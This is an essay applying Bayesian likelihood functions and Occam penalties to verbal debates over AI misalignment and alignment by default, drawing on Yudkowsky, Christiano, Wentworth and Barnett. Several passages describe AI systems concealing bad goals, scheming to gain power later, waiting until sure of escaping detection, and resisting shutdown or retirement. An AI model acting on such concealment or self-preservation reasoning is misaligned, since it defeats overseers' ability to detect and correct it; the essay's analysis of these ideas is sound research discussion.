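# Translating verbal arguments about AI risk into likelihood functions

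## How an argument in words acquires a likelihood, and a penalty for vagueness

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems whose goals are acceptable to the people who have to live with them. Its central dispute is whether the training methods companies use now or will foreseeably use lead to such goals. No mathematical theory settles this question. Writers on both sides argue in words, from analogy and from what they know of how training works, and cite the behaviour of actual systems as evidence.

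Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change a belief. Before an observation can count for or against a claim, someone has to state how probable that observation would be if the claim were true. Arguments in words rarely include this probability. Their wording usually allows several values, and the choice among them can decide which side the evidence favours.

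The *misalignment argument* is the pessimistic case that AI systems trained by foreseeable methods will have goals that lead to catastrophe. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* restates a common version. In this version, training leaves a system with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce rewarded behaviour, but the same drives produce catastrophic behaviour in more powerful systems or on inputs unlike those of training.

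*Alignment by default* is the claim that ordinary training methods will produce AI systems with acceptable goals, without a special breakthrough. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth gave this a chance of about 10% if deep learning simply continued on its course. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is far more confident in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*. He contrasts the classic story, in which training pressure makes an AI value things that humans do not, with the systems he observes, which he finds nice and somewhat naive. This contrast is a Bayesian argument in outline, because it treats pleasant behaviour as improbable under the classic story. The story as told contains no probabilities, so somebody has to supply them to check whether that is true.

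### Hypotheses, outcomes and Bayes factors

*Ockham’s Razor with Polyhedral Dice*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, gives a simple example. Someone picks one of three fair dice at random, with six, twelve or sixty sides, rolls it out of sight and announces a five. Each *hypothesis* is a statement about which die was rolled. Each needs an *outcome space*, the list of mutually exclusive observations over which it must spread a total probability of one. The sixty-sided die gives 1/60 to each number from one to sixty. The probability of a five is therefore 1/6, 1/12 or 1/60, depending on the die. These three probabilities make up the *likelihood function*. They need not add up to one, because each comes from a different hypothesis.

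The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on a rival. The five favours the six-sided die over the sixty-sided one by a factor of 10. To turn this into a belief one also needs the *prior odds*, the relative plausibility of the two hypotheses before the throw, and then:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

All three dice were equally likely at the start, so after a roll of five the probability is 62.5% for the six-sided die, 31.25% for the twelve-sided die and 6.25% for the sixty-sided die. A seven would have ruled out the six-sided die.

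A Bayes factor always compares a hypothesis with an alternative. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, give the example of the claim that 90% of swans are white. One white swan is decisive evidence for this claim if the alternative is that all swans are black. It is almost no evidence if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white. Likewise, good behaviour by an AI assistant can count against the misalignment argument only relative to a definite alternative, such as alignment by default, which also has to be translated from words into a likelihood. These two claims do not cover every possibility, since AI systems might have bad goals that never lead to catastrophe. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, warn that if the truth lies outside the hypotheses under comparison, the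 result is no longer the probability that a hypothesis is true, but only a measure of how well each one predicted the data.

Verbal claims, unlike dice rolls, don't come with known probabilities. In *Bayesian Inference and Testing Any Hypothesis You Can Specify*, Etz, Haaf and colleagues (2018) distinguish a theoretical position, such as "there is some true effect", from a statistical hypothesis precise enough to predict where the data should fall. In their running example, a test of extrasensory perception, a participant guesses 25 times between two options and gets 15 right. The sceptic's position translates easily into the hypothesis that accuracy is exactly one half, which gives 15 hits a probability of 9.74%.

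The sentence "extrasensory perception exists" can be translated into a likelihood in several ways, and the choice affects whether the same data favour the believer or the sceptic. Suppose the power can lift accuracy to any level between 50% and 100%, with all levels equally plausible. Then 15 hits have a probability of 6.43%, and the data favour the sceptic by a factor of 1.51. If the believer allows every accuracy from 0% to 100%, the probability drops to 3.85% and the factor rises to about 2.5. But if the power gives only a slight edge, an accuracy of 53%, the probability is 12.57% and the data favour the believer by a factor of 1.29.

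### Where the penalty comes from

The hypothesis that allows every accuracy does badly at 15 hits because it put most of its probability on scores that did not occur. The support a hypothesis loses in this way is its *Occam penalty*, named after the medieval maxim against needless complication. The penalty follows from the rule that every hypothesis's probabilities sum to one, so the calculation needs no separate penalty for vagueness.

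Suppose a hypothesis H comes in several variants v₁, v₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that say how plausible each variant is if H is true. The weights sum to one. The probability of the data D on H is then a weighted average:

P(D | H) = Σ wᵢ P(D | vᵢ)

Suppose one variant of H has a weight of 0.1 and gives the data a probability of 0.9, while the remaining variants have a combined weight of 0.9 and give the data a probability of 0.1. Then P(D | H) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, one fifth of the best variant's likelihood. The data raise that variant's weight within H from 0.1 to 0.5, so a defender of H can truthfully say that they fit a leading version of the view very well. The likelihood of H is still 0.18, because that version had little weight before the data arrived.

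*Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) derives this penalty for models with adjustable parameters. The probability of the data under such a model is roughly their probability at the best-fitting parameter value, multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is the range of values still plausible after the data divided by the range plausible before. MacKay pictures a model as a collection of equivalent submodels, of which the data leave only one plausible. If there were ten submodels, the factor is one tenth.

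Anyone can cheat by waiting for the data and then proposing the hypothesis that exactly these data had to occur. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this the Sure Thing hypothesis, and no other hypothesis can have a higher likelihood. MacKay answers that there is a similar hypothesis for every possible data set, and because there are so immensely many, each should get only a tiny prior probability. Devising an interpretation of a verbal argument after seeing the evidence is a milder form of the same cheating.

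Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, applied the penalty to a historical dispute in which one side made no specific numerical prediction. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts a little further each century than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers of the 1920s put the excess at 41.6 arc-seconds, with a standard error of about 2. Einstein's general relativity predicted 42.9, and this prediction could not be adjusted. The Newtonian explanations, which included an unseen planet, a ring of matter and a slightly altered law of gravity, each contained a quantity that astronomers could tune to fit the observations. Jefferys and Berger remark that this is why it is not easy to say what those explanations predict.

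They made the Newtonian theory precise by assuming that small anomalies were more likely than large ones, in either direction, with a standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds. A much larger anomaly would have shown up in the orbits of Venus, the earth and Mars. On these assumptions, the observed figure has a probability density of 0.16 under Einstein's theory and 0.0056 under the adjustable Newtonian one. Both theories are consistent with the observation, but it favours Einstein's by 28.6 to 1.

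The 50 was a judgement, so they varied it. No value brings the ratio below 27.76, and the ratio stays at 15 or more if the bell curve is replaced by any other distribution that is symmetrical and falls away from zero. The vague side had to be translated into a distribution, but every distribution in that wide family led to the same conclusion. With arguments about AI, the conclusion may depend on the translation, as a small example can show.

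### One argument, three readings

The numbers in this example are invented. The observation concerns AI assistants in public use and has five possible outcomes. A *reading* of an argument assigns a definite probability to each outcome in a way that the argument's wording allows. The table gives one reading of alignment by default and three of the misalignment argument.

| Outcome | Alignment by default | Misalignment: open hostility | Misalignment: diffuse | Misalignment: concealment |
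|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Almost always cooperative | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B. Mostly cooperative, some cheating | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C. Frequent cheating and deception | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| D. Frequent sabotage | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| E. Openly hostile | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Under the open-hostility reading, a system with bad goals acts on them where people can see it. This is a *sharp reading*, meaning that it puts most of its probability on a few outcomes. The *diffuse reading* spreads its probability over many outcomes, on the ground that we can infer little about a system's conduct from an argument about its goals. Under the concealment reading, a system with bad goals has reason to hide them for now. The strongest form of this reading is *scheming*, in which the system behaves well in training so that it can later gain power for its own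 goals.

Suppose B happens. B is 3.75 times as likely under alignment by default as under the open-hostility reading of the misalignment argument (0.30 divided by 0.08), and 1.5 times as likely as under the diffuse reading. Under the concealment reading, B is 1.17 times as likely as under alignment by default. Someone who began with even odds between the two claims would then give the misalignment argument a probability of 21%, 40% or 54%, depending on the reading. These probabilities fall on both sides of 50%, unlike those for the readings of the Newtonian theory.

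The concealment reading assigns probabilities close to those of alignment by default in every row. The largest ratio between them is 2, at outcome D, so no single observation from this list can favor one over the other by more than that. Etz and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they compare an accuracy of 50% with one of 53%. Even the most extreme result from 25 guesses favors one over the other by a factor of at most 4.7. When an argument avoids a penalty by predicting what its rival predicts, the evidence can't favor it by much either.

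The result depends just as much on how one reads the rival. If a bolder defender of alignment by default puts 0.90 on A and 0.08 on B, observing B gives a likelihood ratio, relative to alignment by default, of 1 for the open-hostility reading, 2.5 for the diffuse reading and about 4.4 for the concealment reading.

The penalty for vagueness on one observation is limited. A uniform reading over N outcomes gives each a probability of 1/N, and no rival can give any outcome more than 1, so the uniform reading loses by at most a factor of N. With five outcomes the limit is 5, and against the alignment-by-default column in the table the loss never exceeds a factor of 3. There is no such limit for a sharp reading that gives the actual outcome a low probability. If A occurs, the open-hostility reading loses to alignment-by-default by a factor of 30. If it had given A a probability of 0.001, it would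 lose by a factor of 600, and if it had given A zero, the observation would refute it.

A precise prediction makes up for that risk if it proves right. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared a forecast of three rainy days next month with a forecast that names the three days. Van Dongen and colleagues count 4,060 ways to place three rainy days in a 30-day month. If the looser forecast spreads its probability evenly over all of them and the exact forecast proves right, the exact forecast's likelihood is 4,060 times that of the looser one.

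The limit of N applies to each observation, so the total loss can grow as observations accumulate. If every new generation of assistants is a fresh draw from the table, three generations at B raise the diffuse reading's loss to a factor of about 3.4 and the open-hostility reading's loss to about 53. But "anything could happen" can also mean that one of the five outcomes will hold permanently and nobody yet knows which. Both versions of the diffuse reading assign the same probabilities to the first observation, including 0.20 for B, but in the permanent version every later B is certain. Three Bs in a row therefore still have a probability of 0.20, against 0.027 for an alignment by default that treats each generation as a fresh draw, and the misalignment argument is favored by a factor of 7.4. If alignment by default also describes a permanent but unknown state, it stays ahead by a factor of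 1.5 however many Bs arrive.

A uniform reading also depends on how one divides the outcomes. Merging C, D and E into a single outcome, "worse than B", raises B's probability to one third and turns the loss of 1.5 into a gain of 1.11, without any new evidence about AI. Splitting A into four grades of cooperation instead lowers B's probability to one eighth and increases the loss to 2.4. Merging C, D and E doesn't change the B entry in any other column, because those entries are direct judgments of B's probability and don't depend on the number of outcomes listed.

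The guessing experiment contains the same trap. A hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over the 26 possible scores, from 0 to 25, gives 15 hits a probability of 1/26, or 3.85%. A hypothesis that spreads it evenly over the individual sequences of hits and misses gives 15 hits 9.74%, because many more sequences contain 15 hits than contain, say, 24. This second hypothesis is the sceptic's hypothesis of pure chance, which is uniform over sequences but fairly sharp over scores.

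### Ambiguity and spread

A flat column of probabilities can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which claim an argument makes. *Spread* is the uncertainty about outcomes that remains once the claim's meaning is fixed. If a friend says they threw "the big die", and both a twelve-sided and a sixty-sided die were on the table, the report is ambiguous. If they meant the twelve-sided die, it could still have landed on any of twelve faces, which is spread. Asking the friend which die they meant removes the ambiguity but not the spread.

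The weighted-average formula does not distinguish an ambiguous argument from a sincere claim that all five outcomes are equally likely. A reader who cannot tell which of the three readings an author intended, and who weights them equally, gets a probability for B of (0.08 + 0.20 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.21. An author who believes all five outcomes are equally likely gives B a probability of 0.20. If the first author meant concealment, the 0.08 that lowers the average comes from a claim that author never made.

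A less innocent author might claim, whichever outcome occurred, that the argument had meant exactly that one. This amounts to holding five Sure Things, one for each outcome. Weighted equally, they average to a probability of 0.20 for each outcome, which is the same as the diffuse reading. Ambiguity can therefore hide either a definite claim or the lack of one, and whether it should lower an argument's score as spread does is disputed.

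### The choices in every translation

Whoever translates an argument has to settle the outcome space first, which means listing the outcomes and defining what counts as each one. The cheating in outcome B, for example, could mean exploiting loopholes in programming tests or lying to users, and the definition could include results from deliberately hostile laboratory tests or only ordinary use. Two people who agree about the argument can disagree about its probabilities because they have defined the outcomes differently.

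*Auxiliary assumptions* are the further premises an argument needs before it implies anything about a given observation. The open-hostility reading needs the premise that a system's goals show in its everyday conduct, and the concealment reading needs the premise that the system understands its own situation well enough to plan around it. In the version of the misalignment argument in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the catastrophic behaviour occurs in more powerful systems and on unfamiliar inputs. That version does not assign B a probability until someone adds a premise about present assistants and ordinary requests. Another auxiliary assumption is whether successive observations are fresh draws or signs of one lasting state. In the case of three Bs, changing this assumption was enough to change the winner.

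The remaining step is to choose weights for the variants. In the earlier calculation, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gave the data a probability of 0.18, and swapping them gives 0.82. The claim that AI systems will have alien drives does not include probabilities for whether those drives show early, show late or stay hidden, and people dispute the rules for filling that gap. MacKay treats two models with the same parameters but different weights on them as different models. By that standard, the misalignment argument is a family of hypotheses, one for each choice of weights.

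The choice of weights still matters when there is plenty of evidence. According to Schad and colleagues, the estimate of a parameter may then hardly depend on the prior weights, but the Bayes factor can still depend on them strongly because it compares what the models predicted in advance. They add that, on a strict view, the information in those weights should be independent of the data. Jefferys and Berger likewise insist on fixing the Newtonian predictions without regard to the observed figure, though they were writing some seventy years after the dispute. The delay did not change their conclusion, since every spread they tried favoured Einstein. Anyone who assigns weights to the misalignment argument today already knows a good deal about how assistants behave. In the five-outcome example, a person who knows that B has occurred can make the result favour either side by moving weight between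 open hostility and concealment.

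## The sharp reading: the arguments commit themselves to outcomes

Probability can move freely between open hostility and concealment because the five-outcome table covers how AI assistants behave today. Defenders of the misalignment argument think this is the wrong behavior to test it against. In their view, the argument has definite implications for what happens once someone builds AI far more capable than people, but implies little about the years before.

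Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in writing whether AI will transform the economy gradually. *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, predicts that it will. Christiano's test of gradualness is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In response, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ended.

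Yudkowsky was far less sure about everything in between. He said his confident statements concern what happens after AI has climbed out of the atmosphere and the turbulence has died down. Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, was then new. He thought he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He also sketched a path that would suit Christiano, in which a language model persuades voters to accept open borders and more housing, world output doubles over four years, and truly general AI takes all of that time to arrive, but everyone still dies at the end.

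### Hard calls and easy calls

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, turns this attitude into a distinction between hard and easy calls. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of the book's examples. It is safe to predict that a lottery player will lose, even though nobody can tell which numbers the player will pick or which will come up. Similarly, we can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt without being able to track its molecules.

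In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler lists the hard calls about AI, including when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need a new approach beyond language models, and by what steps it would defeat us. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the easy call that, by default, people who build superhuman AI lose control of it. This claim is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, so nobody can test it directly on a system that isn't superhuman, and a world that never builds one doesn't refute it.

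The book also contains a detailed story of extinction. *Resources for Part II*, the book's online supplement, says the story is not a prediction, though it may look like a hard call presented as an easy one. Each choice in the story may be plausible, but a particular path soon becomes very unlikely. If a story has ten turning points, each with a 70% chance of going as told, the whole story has a probability of about 3%. Extinction can still be likely if most of the other paths also lead to it.

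When MIRI published its communications strategy in 2024, defenders offered further examples in the online discussion that followed. One was that we can say something reasonable about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Another was Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. An ordinary player can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does.

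The radioactive atom is the easiest example to calculate. Suppose an atom has a half-life of one minute. It has an even chance of decaying in the first minute and, if it survives, an even chance in each minute after that. The probability that it survives an hour is therefore 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 9 in 10¹⁹. We can be nearly certain that the atom will decay within the hour, even though we can't predict when.

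### What an easy call does to the likelihood

Write C for catastrophe after someone builds superhuman AI, and p for the path the world takes until then. The claim that many paths lead to the same destination amounts to this:

P(C | p) ≈ P(C) for every likely path p

By Bayes' theorem, it follows that P(p | C) ≈ P(p | not C). The path is then about as probable in worlds that end in catastrophe as in worlds that don't, so we learn almost nothing about the outcome by watching the path. Someone who puts catastrophe at 95% whichever path the world takes will still put it at 95% after ten more years of watching.

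Someone who predicts a particular path for AI can still gain or lose support relative to someone who predicts none. Take three futures for Codex as seen from 2021: stagnation, smooth growth in usefulness, and a sudden leap. Suppose we read Yudkowsky as giving each a probability of one third, while a gradualist such as Christiano gives 0.70 to smooth growth and 0.15 to each of the others. These numbers are invented, but they match the two men's attitudes. Smooth growth would then favour Christiano by a factor of 2.1, and either of the other outcomes would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.2. But smooth growth would only support Christiano's view that AI will improve in small steps, which doesn't imply that its goals will be good.

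Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy events at the end and none beforehand, so he could not tell "what's prohibited". He was willing to accept that their real disagreement might have no observable consequences yet, but he argued that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim that history had borne out his worldview. Yudkowsky had done so a few hours earlier, when he wrote that the kind of people persuaded by essays like Christiano's had been unprepared for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The objection is fair, because a person who spreads probability evenly over paths cannot take credit for having foreseen the one that occurred.

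On this reading, the likelihood still isn't perfectly flat. When Christiano described trillions of dollars flowing into AI research before the end, with similarly large revenues, Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. World economic growth of 10% in a year, if clearly caused by AI, would have sounded to him much more like Christiano's view coming true, though his own view did not rule it out.

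He also expected that before any AI plans to hide its actions from its operators, a less capable one will partly understand its situation and avoid some of the behavior they would detect as bad, and that they will probably be pleased with it. An AI has a reason to strike only if it is sure of escaping detection, so one that can hide most but not all of its intentions has a reason to wait. This premise brings the misalignment argument close to the concealment reading, under which polite assistants are almost as likely if AI is misaligned as if it is aligned by default.

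Confidence in the easy call must therefore come almost entirely from arguments that precede the observations. Someone who ends up at 95% after evidence that could shift the odds by at most a factor of two in either direction must have started between about 90% and 97%.

Yudkowsky's arguments for a high prior are mostly about what kinds of minds are possible. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by fairly few genes, but only humans build spaceships, so he concludes that a modest change in design can bring a huge gain in general ability. The 2025 book adds an argument about goals. Lawfare quotes its claim that a mind trained to succeed is "being trained to want", as a chess engine comes to protect its queen because doing so helps it win. The book also compares an AI's unintended goals to the human craving for ice cream and Doritos. If these arguments justify a prior of 95%, the sharp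 reading doesn't need support from how assistants behave, but if they justify 30%, observing assistants won't raise the figure much, because the reading's likelihood function is flat.

### Whether an ending can come without a path

Matthew Barnett, a critic of MIRI's position, thought several people there put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development. His own figure was below 20%. Moving from 20% to 80% takes a Bayes factor of 16, far more than a few observations can provide under a nearly flat reading.

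Barnett granted that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the route to it. Chemists can often name the stable products of a reaction even when they can barely observe its short-lived intermediates. He pointed out that they can do this because they know from both theory and experiment that the reaction settles into an equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that a world with advanced AI settles into one particular state however it develops. Such an argument would also have to show that all humans are dead in that state.

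He thought the chess example assumed most of what was in dispute. Chess has two players with opposed aims, and the rules define a win. To apply the example to AI, one has to assume that all of humanity is on one side and all AI systems are on the other, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing the opponent rather than ending up with more resources. The book's argument that training produces wants addresses one of these assumptions but doesn't settle the others.

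Another participant objected that knowing how something ends usually allows some predictions about what happens on the way, though rarely about everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth may not know its colour, but can say where in the sky it will appear next month. Someone who forecast millions of Covid-19 infections after five months also had a forecast for the two-month mark. On this view, it is reasonable to ask Yudkowsky for the intermediate predictions that follow from his own theory, but not for the date of the next breakthrough.

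A defender replied that Leonardo da Vinci could reason from birds that people would one day fly, without knowing what a working aircraft would look like. Barnett accepted this kind of reasoning for the claims that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. But an 80% chance of extinction in a given century is a much stronger claim, and nobody could have predicted from birds when people would fly or how many would die in aircraft.

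The climate example is the weakest. Barnett observed that the climate of 2040 is no harder to predict than the climate of 2100. Climate is easier to predict than weather because it is an average, not because the date is later. A defender repaired the example with a possible collapse of the Gulf Stream. He roughly estimated a 60% chance that the current would still be flowing in 2040 and a more than 95% chance that it would have stopped by 2100. The later state is more predictable here because the change happens once and does not reverse. But this forecast also gives a probability of collapse by every year in between, so what happens in any of those years could count against it.

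The atom example has the same structure, and it supports the critics more than its defender may have intended. An atom with a half-life of one minute has only a 1/1024 chance of being intact after ten minutes. Someone who thinks the half-life is a day would put that chance at 99.5%, so finding the atom intact favours the longer half-life by a factor of about 1,000. The certainty that the atom will decay within the hour also depends entirely on knowing the half-life. Someone who thought a minute and a thousand years equally likely would give the atom about an even chance of surviving the hour.

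Yudkowsky could reply that a year without catastrophe counts against a theory only if the theory made catastrophe possible that year, and that his theory requires AI systems nobody had yet built. A nuclear pile, his favourite comparison, likewise goes from harmless to explosive with a tiny change in design. Each neutron in a pile causes on average some number k of further neutrons. If k is 0.999, a population of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over ten thousand generations, and if k is 1.001, it grows by about the same factor.

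This reply only partly works, because physicists can tell when a pile is nearing the threshold. Below it, each neutron from an outside source gives rise to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999, so a detector beside the pile shows how close k is to 1. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. Christiano proposed tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky said this would be a cool thing to measure but doubted it was relevant to anything important, and he did not know what belonged on the vertical axis of a graph of real AI progress.

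The chess example holds up better here than Barnett allowed. A player losing to Stockfish may see nothing wrong until shortly before the end, while a second engine analysing the game would have shown the advantage growing for twenty moves. The intermediate evidence exists, but only a strong enough observer can read it. If AI resembles this case, the missing predictions reflect a limit on what people can recognise, so their absence is only weak evidence against the theory. But the ordinary player expects Stockfish to win because it has won so many games, and superintelligence has no such record.

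Examples like these show that a person can be certain of an outcome without knowing the route to it. In each, the certainty comes from a known law, known odds or a long record, whereas for AI it has to come from the prior arguments. Most of the examples also yield intermediate facts for anyone who knows where to look. A defender who says that the misalignment argument yields none needs to explain why it is an exception.

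### Wentworth's version of alignment by default

Alignment by default also has a sharp reading. Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* predates today's assistants and argues from the internal structure of neural networks.

Wentworth begins with a system trained only to predict. If it predicts people well, it must contain information about what they value, because their values affect what they do. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would also contain this information, but no one could point to the part that is the person's values. Wentworth calls the missing pointer an *embedding*. Networks trained to predict have simple embeddings of many complicated things. For example, a single neuron, or one direction in the network's activity, may respond to trees.

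Wentworth explains this with the idea of a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference at a distance, so a system with limited capacity benefits from discarding them and keeping only the summary "tree". He expects "human" to work the same way, with human values as one component of that abstraction. He assigns about 70% probability to the claim that a broad class of predictive systems will end up with a simple embedding of human values.

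The next step is to train the system on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy because they record only what people approved or reported, and a system that models the collection process exactly will learn to produce whatever that process rewards. But if the data are noisy enough to be consistent with people's real values, the easiest way for the system to score well may be to use the representation of those values that it already has. The data must therefore be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how they were collected. Wentworth warns that there may be no data that meet both conditions. If the system already represents human values, he puts the chance of alignment by this route at 10–20%.

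Multiplying the two steps gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall short-term figure of about 10%. For the long term he suggests perhaps half of that, because the first aligned system would have to help align its successors.

His version succeeds only if the AI has a basically correct model of human values and pursues them, so a system that follows a rough approximation of those values doesn't count. It also can't succeed in a network that has no simple embedding of human values. If we take 15% for the second step, the whole route has a probability of 10.5%. Proof that the embedding exists would raise this to 15%, a Bayes factor of 1.5, and proof that it doesn't would lower it to zero. Either proof would be hard to get, since Wentworth doubts that we would recognise the embedding if we saw it.

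Wentworth's version is nearly as flat about conduct as Yudkowsky's is about the path. The main failure he expects is deception in a broad sense, in which trial and error produces a system that appears to do what people want. He adds that we could not tell for sure whether alignment by default had worked. Suppose an aligned system behaves cooperatively in public with probability 0.95, and one selected for looking good does so with probability 0.90. Cooperation then favours alignment by a factor of 1.06.

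Wentworth later narrowed the first step. He gave a probability of at least 85% to the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less certain that human values are. If human values are not, an AI could have a clear concept of a flourishing child without any compact representation of how much people want children to flourish.

Later defenders, who could observe language models, changed the claim more than Wentworth did. Garriga-Alonso's confidence comes largely from how AI assistants behave. His argument doesn't depend on finding an embedding, and "acceptable goals" is a lower standard than a basically correct model of human values. Some defenders set an even lower standard, partial alignment that other safeguards can strengthen.

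This change made the claim much easier to test. If an argument draws its confidence from good conduct, frequent deception in ordinary use is evidence against it, whereas under Wentworth's version the same deception could be the failure he had given a 90% chance. Milder failures also count against the bolder version. In the five-outcome example, if assistants mostly cooperate but sometimes cheat, the evidence favors the more cautious defender over the bolder one by a factor of 3.75.

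## The diffuse reading: the arguments fit whatever happens

Barnett's objections to the chess and climate examples were part of a wider complaint in the same 2024 discussion. He wrote that MIRI's arguments are informal and rely on analogies and metaphors rather than models that anyone could check, which made them hard to answer precisely, and that its researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. As far as he knew, MIRI had not made one major prediction about AI in twenty years that later evidence confirmed. He thought that someone with enough insight to be nearly certain of extinction should also be able to predict something surprising sooner. He also started from a low prior, based on how earlier technologies had turned out, so he considered it premature to shut down a whole field because of these arguments.

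Barnett objected more to how MIRI argues than to what it concludes. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who described his own views as a less extreme version of MIRI's, asked whether Barnett had the same objection to him. Barnett said he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions about the next several years.

### Two charges in one essay

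Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made the fuller case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour with AI. In the chapter with the book's main argument for misalignment, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two alien creatures, more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI company, and effectively no research on real systems. The book's theory concerns what existing training methods produce, so they think it should imply something about the systems those methods have already produced. They do not demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

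They argue that the theory's claims may always have been "vague enough to accommodate any observation", which describes a diffuse reading. They also argue that the theory "would most naturally predict" plots against humanity. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that training never covered, yet the three wrote that, as of November 2025, people rarely, if ever, caught these systems planning to kill everyone. This second criticism describes a sharp reading that failed.

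In the five-outcome example, suppose people catch AI systems plotting only if D or E occurs. The combined probability of those two outcomes is 40% under the diffuse reading, 70% under the open-hostility reading, and 3% under alignment by default. If nobody catches a plot, that favors alignment by default over the diffuse reading by a factor of 1.6 and over the open-hostility reading by a factor of 3.2. The difference grows if we know exactly which outcome occurred. If it was A, the factors are 3 and 30.

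Both penalties can't apply in full to the same reading, because its probabilities must sum to one. A reading loses by a factor of 10 when no plot appears only if it gave D and E about 90%. That leaves about 10% for A, B and C together, so the reading can't be said to fit whatever happens. A reading can be somewhat vague and somewhat wrong, but a critic who multiplies 1.6 by 3.2 and applies the product to one argument counts the same misplaced probability twice.

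Barnett and colleagues come close to noticing this. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares may be reinterpreting their past claims, or that the claims may have been vague from the start, and that either way the resulting theory is unfalsifiable. The likelihood depends heavily on which of these is true. If the claims once predicted plots, they were falsifiable and the evidence has gone against them. If they never predicted anything specific, the evidence so far counts only a little against them, and most of the case against them has to come from the prior.

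The essay's best-known example is about the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI's friendly words are weak evidence about what goes on inside it, because its developers trained it until it produced such words. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this of anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone. A poisoner is as likely to bring cookies as a generous colleague is, so the cookies don't change the odds. The suspicion is absurd because we know from long experience that hardly any coworkers are poisoners. We have no such experience of superhuman minds produced by training, and the two sides disagree about what prior to use in its place.

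### When the reading changes

The critics have a good answer to the complaint that their charges conflict. They say each charge applies at a different time. On this account, the pessimists' arguments at first suggested that AI would cause obvious trouble, and when AI assistants turned out to be pleasant, the pessimists reinterpreted those arguments so that this was no surprise. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, and have since declared their theories compatible with each new piece of evidence.

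The five-outcome example shows how large the penalty for such a change should be. A defender who waits for the outcome and then adopts whichever of the three readings fits it best claims a probability of 0.50 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.20 for C, 0.30 for D and 0.40 for E. These add up to 1.75. Scaling them down to sum to one gives B a probability of 0.20, the same as the diffuse reading gives it. Someone who moves freely between sharp readings should therefore receive about the same penalty as someone who was vague from the start.

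Old texts give mixed evidence on whether the pessimists did move. Arbital, an online encyclopaedia for which Yudkowsky apparently wrote most of the entries, has an entry on AI systems that understand their own situation. According to the entry, once a system knows that it is an AI running on a computer and that its programmers could switch it off, it will by default look for ways to prevent this. In 2025 a critic argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, fitted the description, and asked if anyone would predict that it would try to hack its maker to avoid retirement. A defender replied that a system with a real grasp of its situation would know that the attempt would fail, and would choose another strategy. This is reasonable to expect of a clever system, but it means that people mostly can't check the prediction any more.

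On the other hand, Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that he expected AI systems to hide some of their bad behaviour and their operators to be pleased with them. So he can't have invented the concealment reading to explain why today's assistants are polite.

One reading can also support two statements by Yudkowsky and Soares that may seem to need different ones. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a list of AI misbehaviour is just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, and that the usual helpfulness of AI systems is "not in tension" with the theory. A system that deeply wants to help and a system with strange drives that happen to line up with helpfulness will both behave well in ordinary use. They should differ in unusual or high-pressure situations, so only those situations provide a test.

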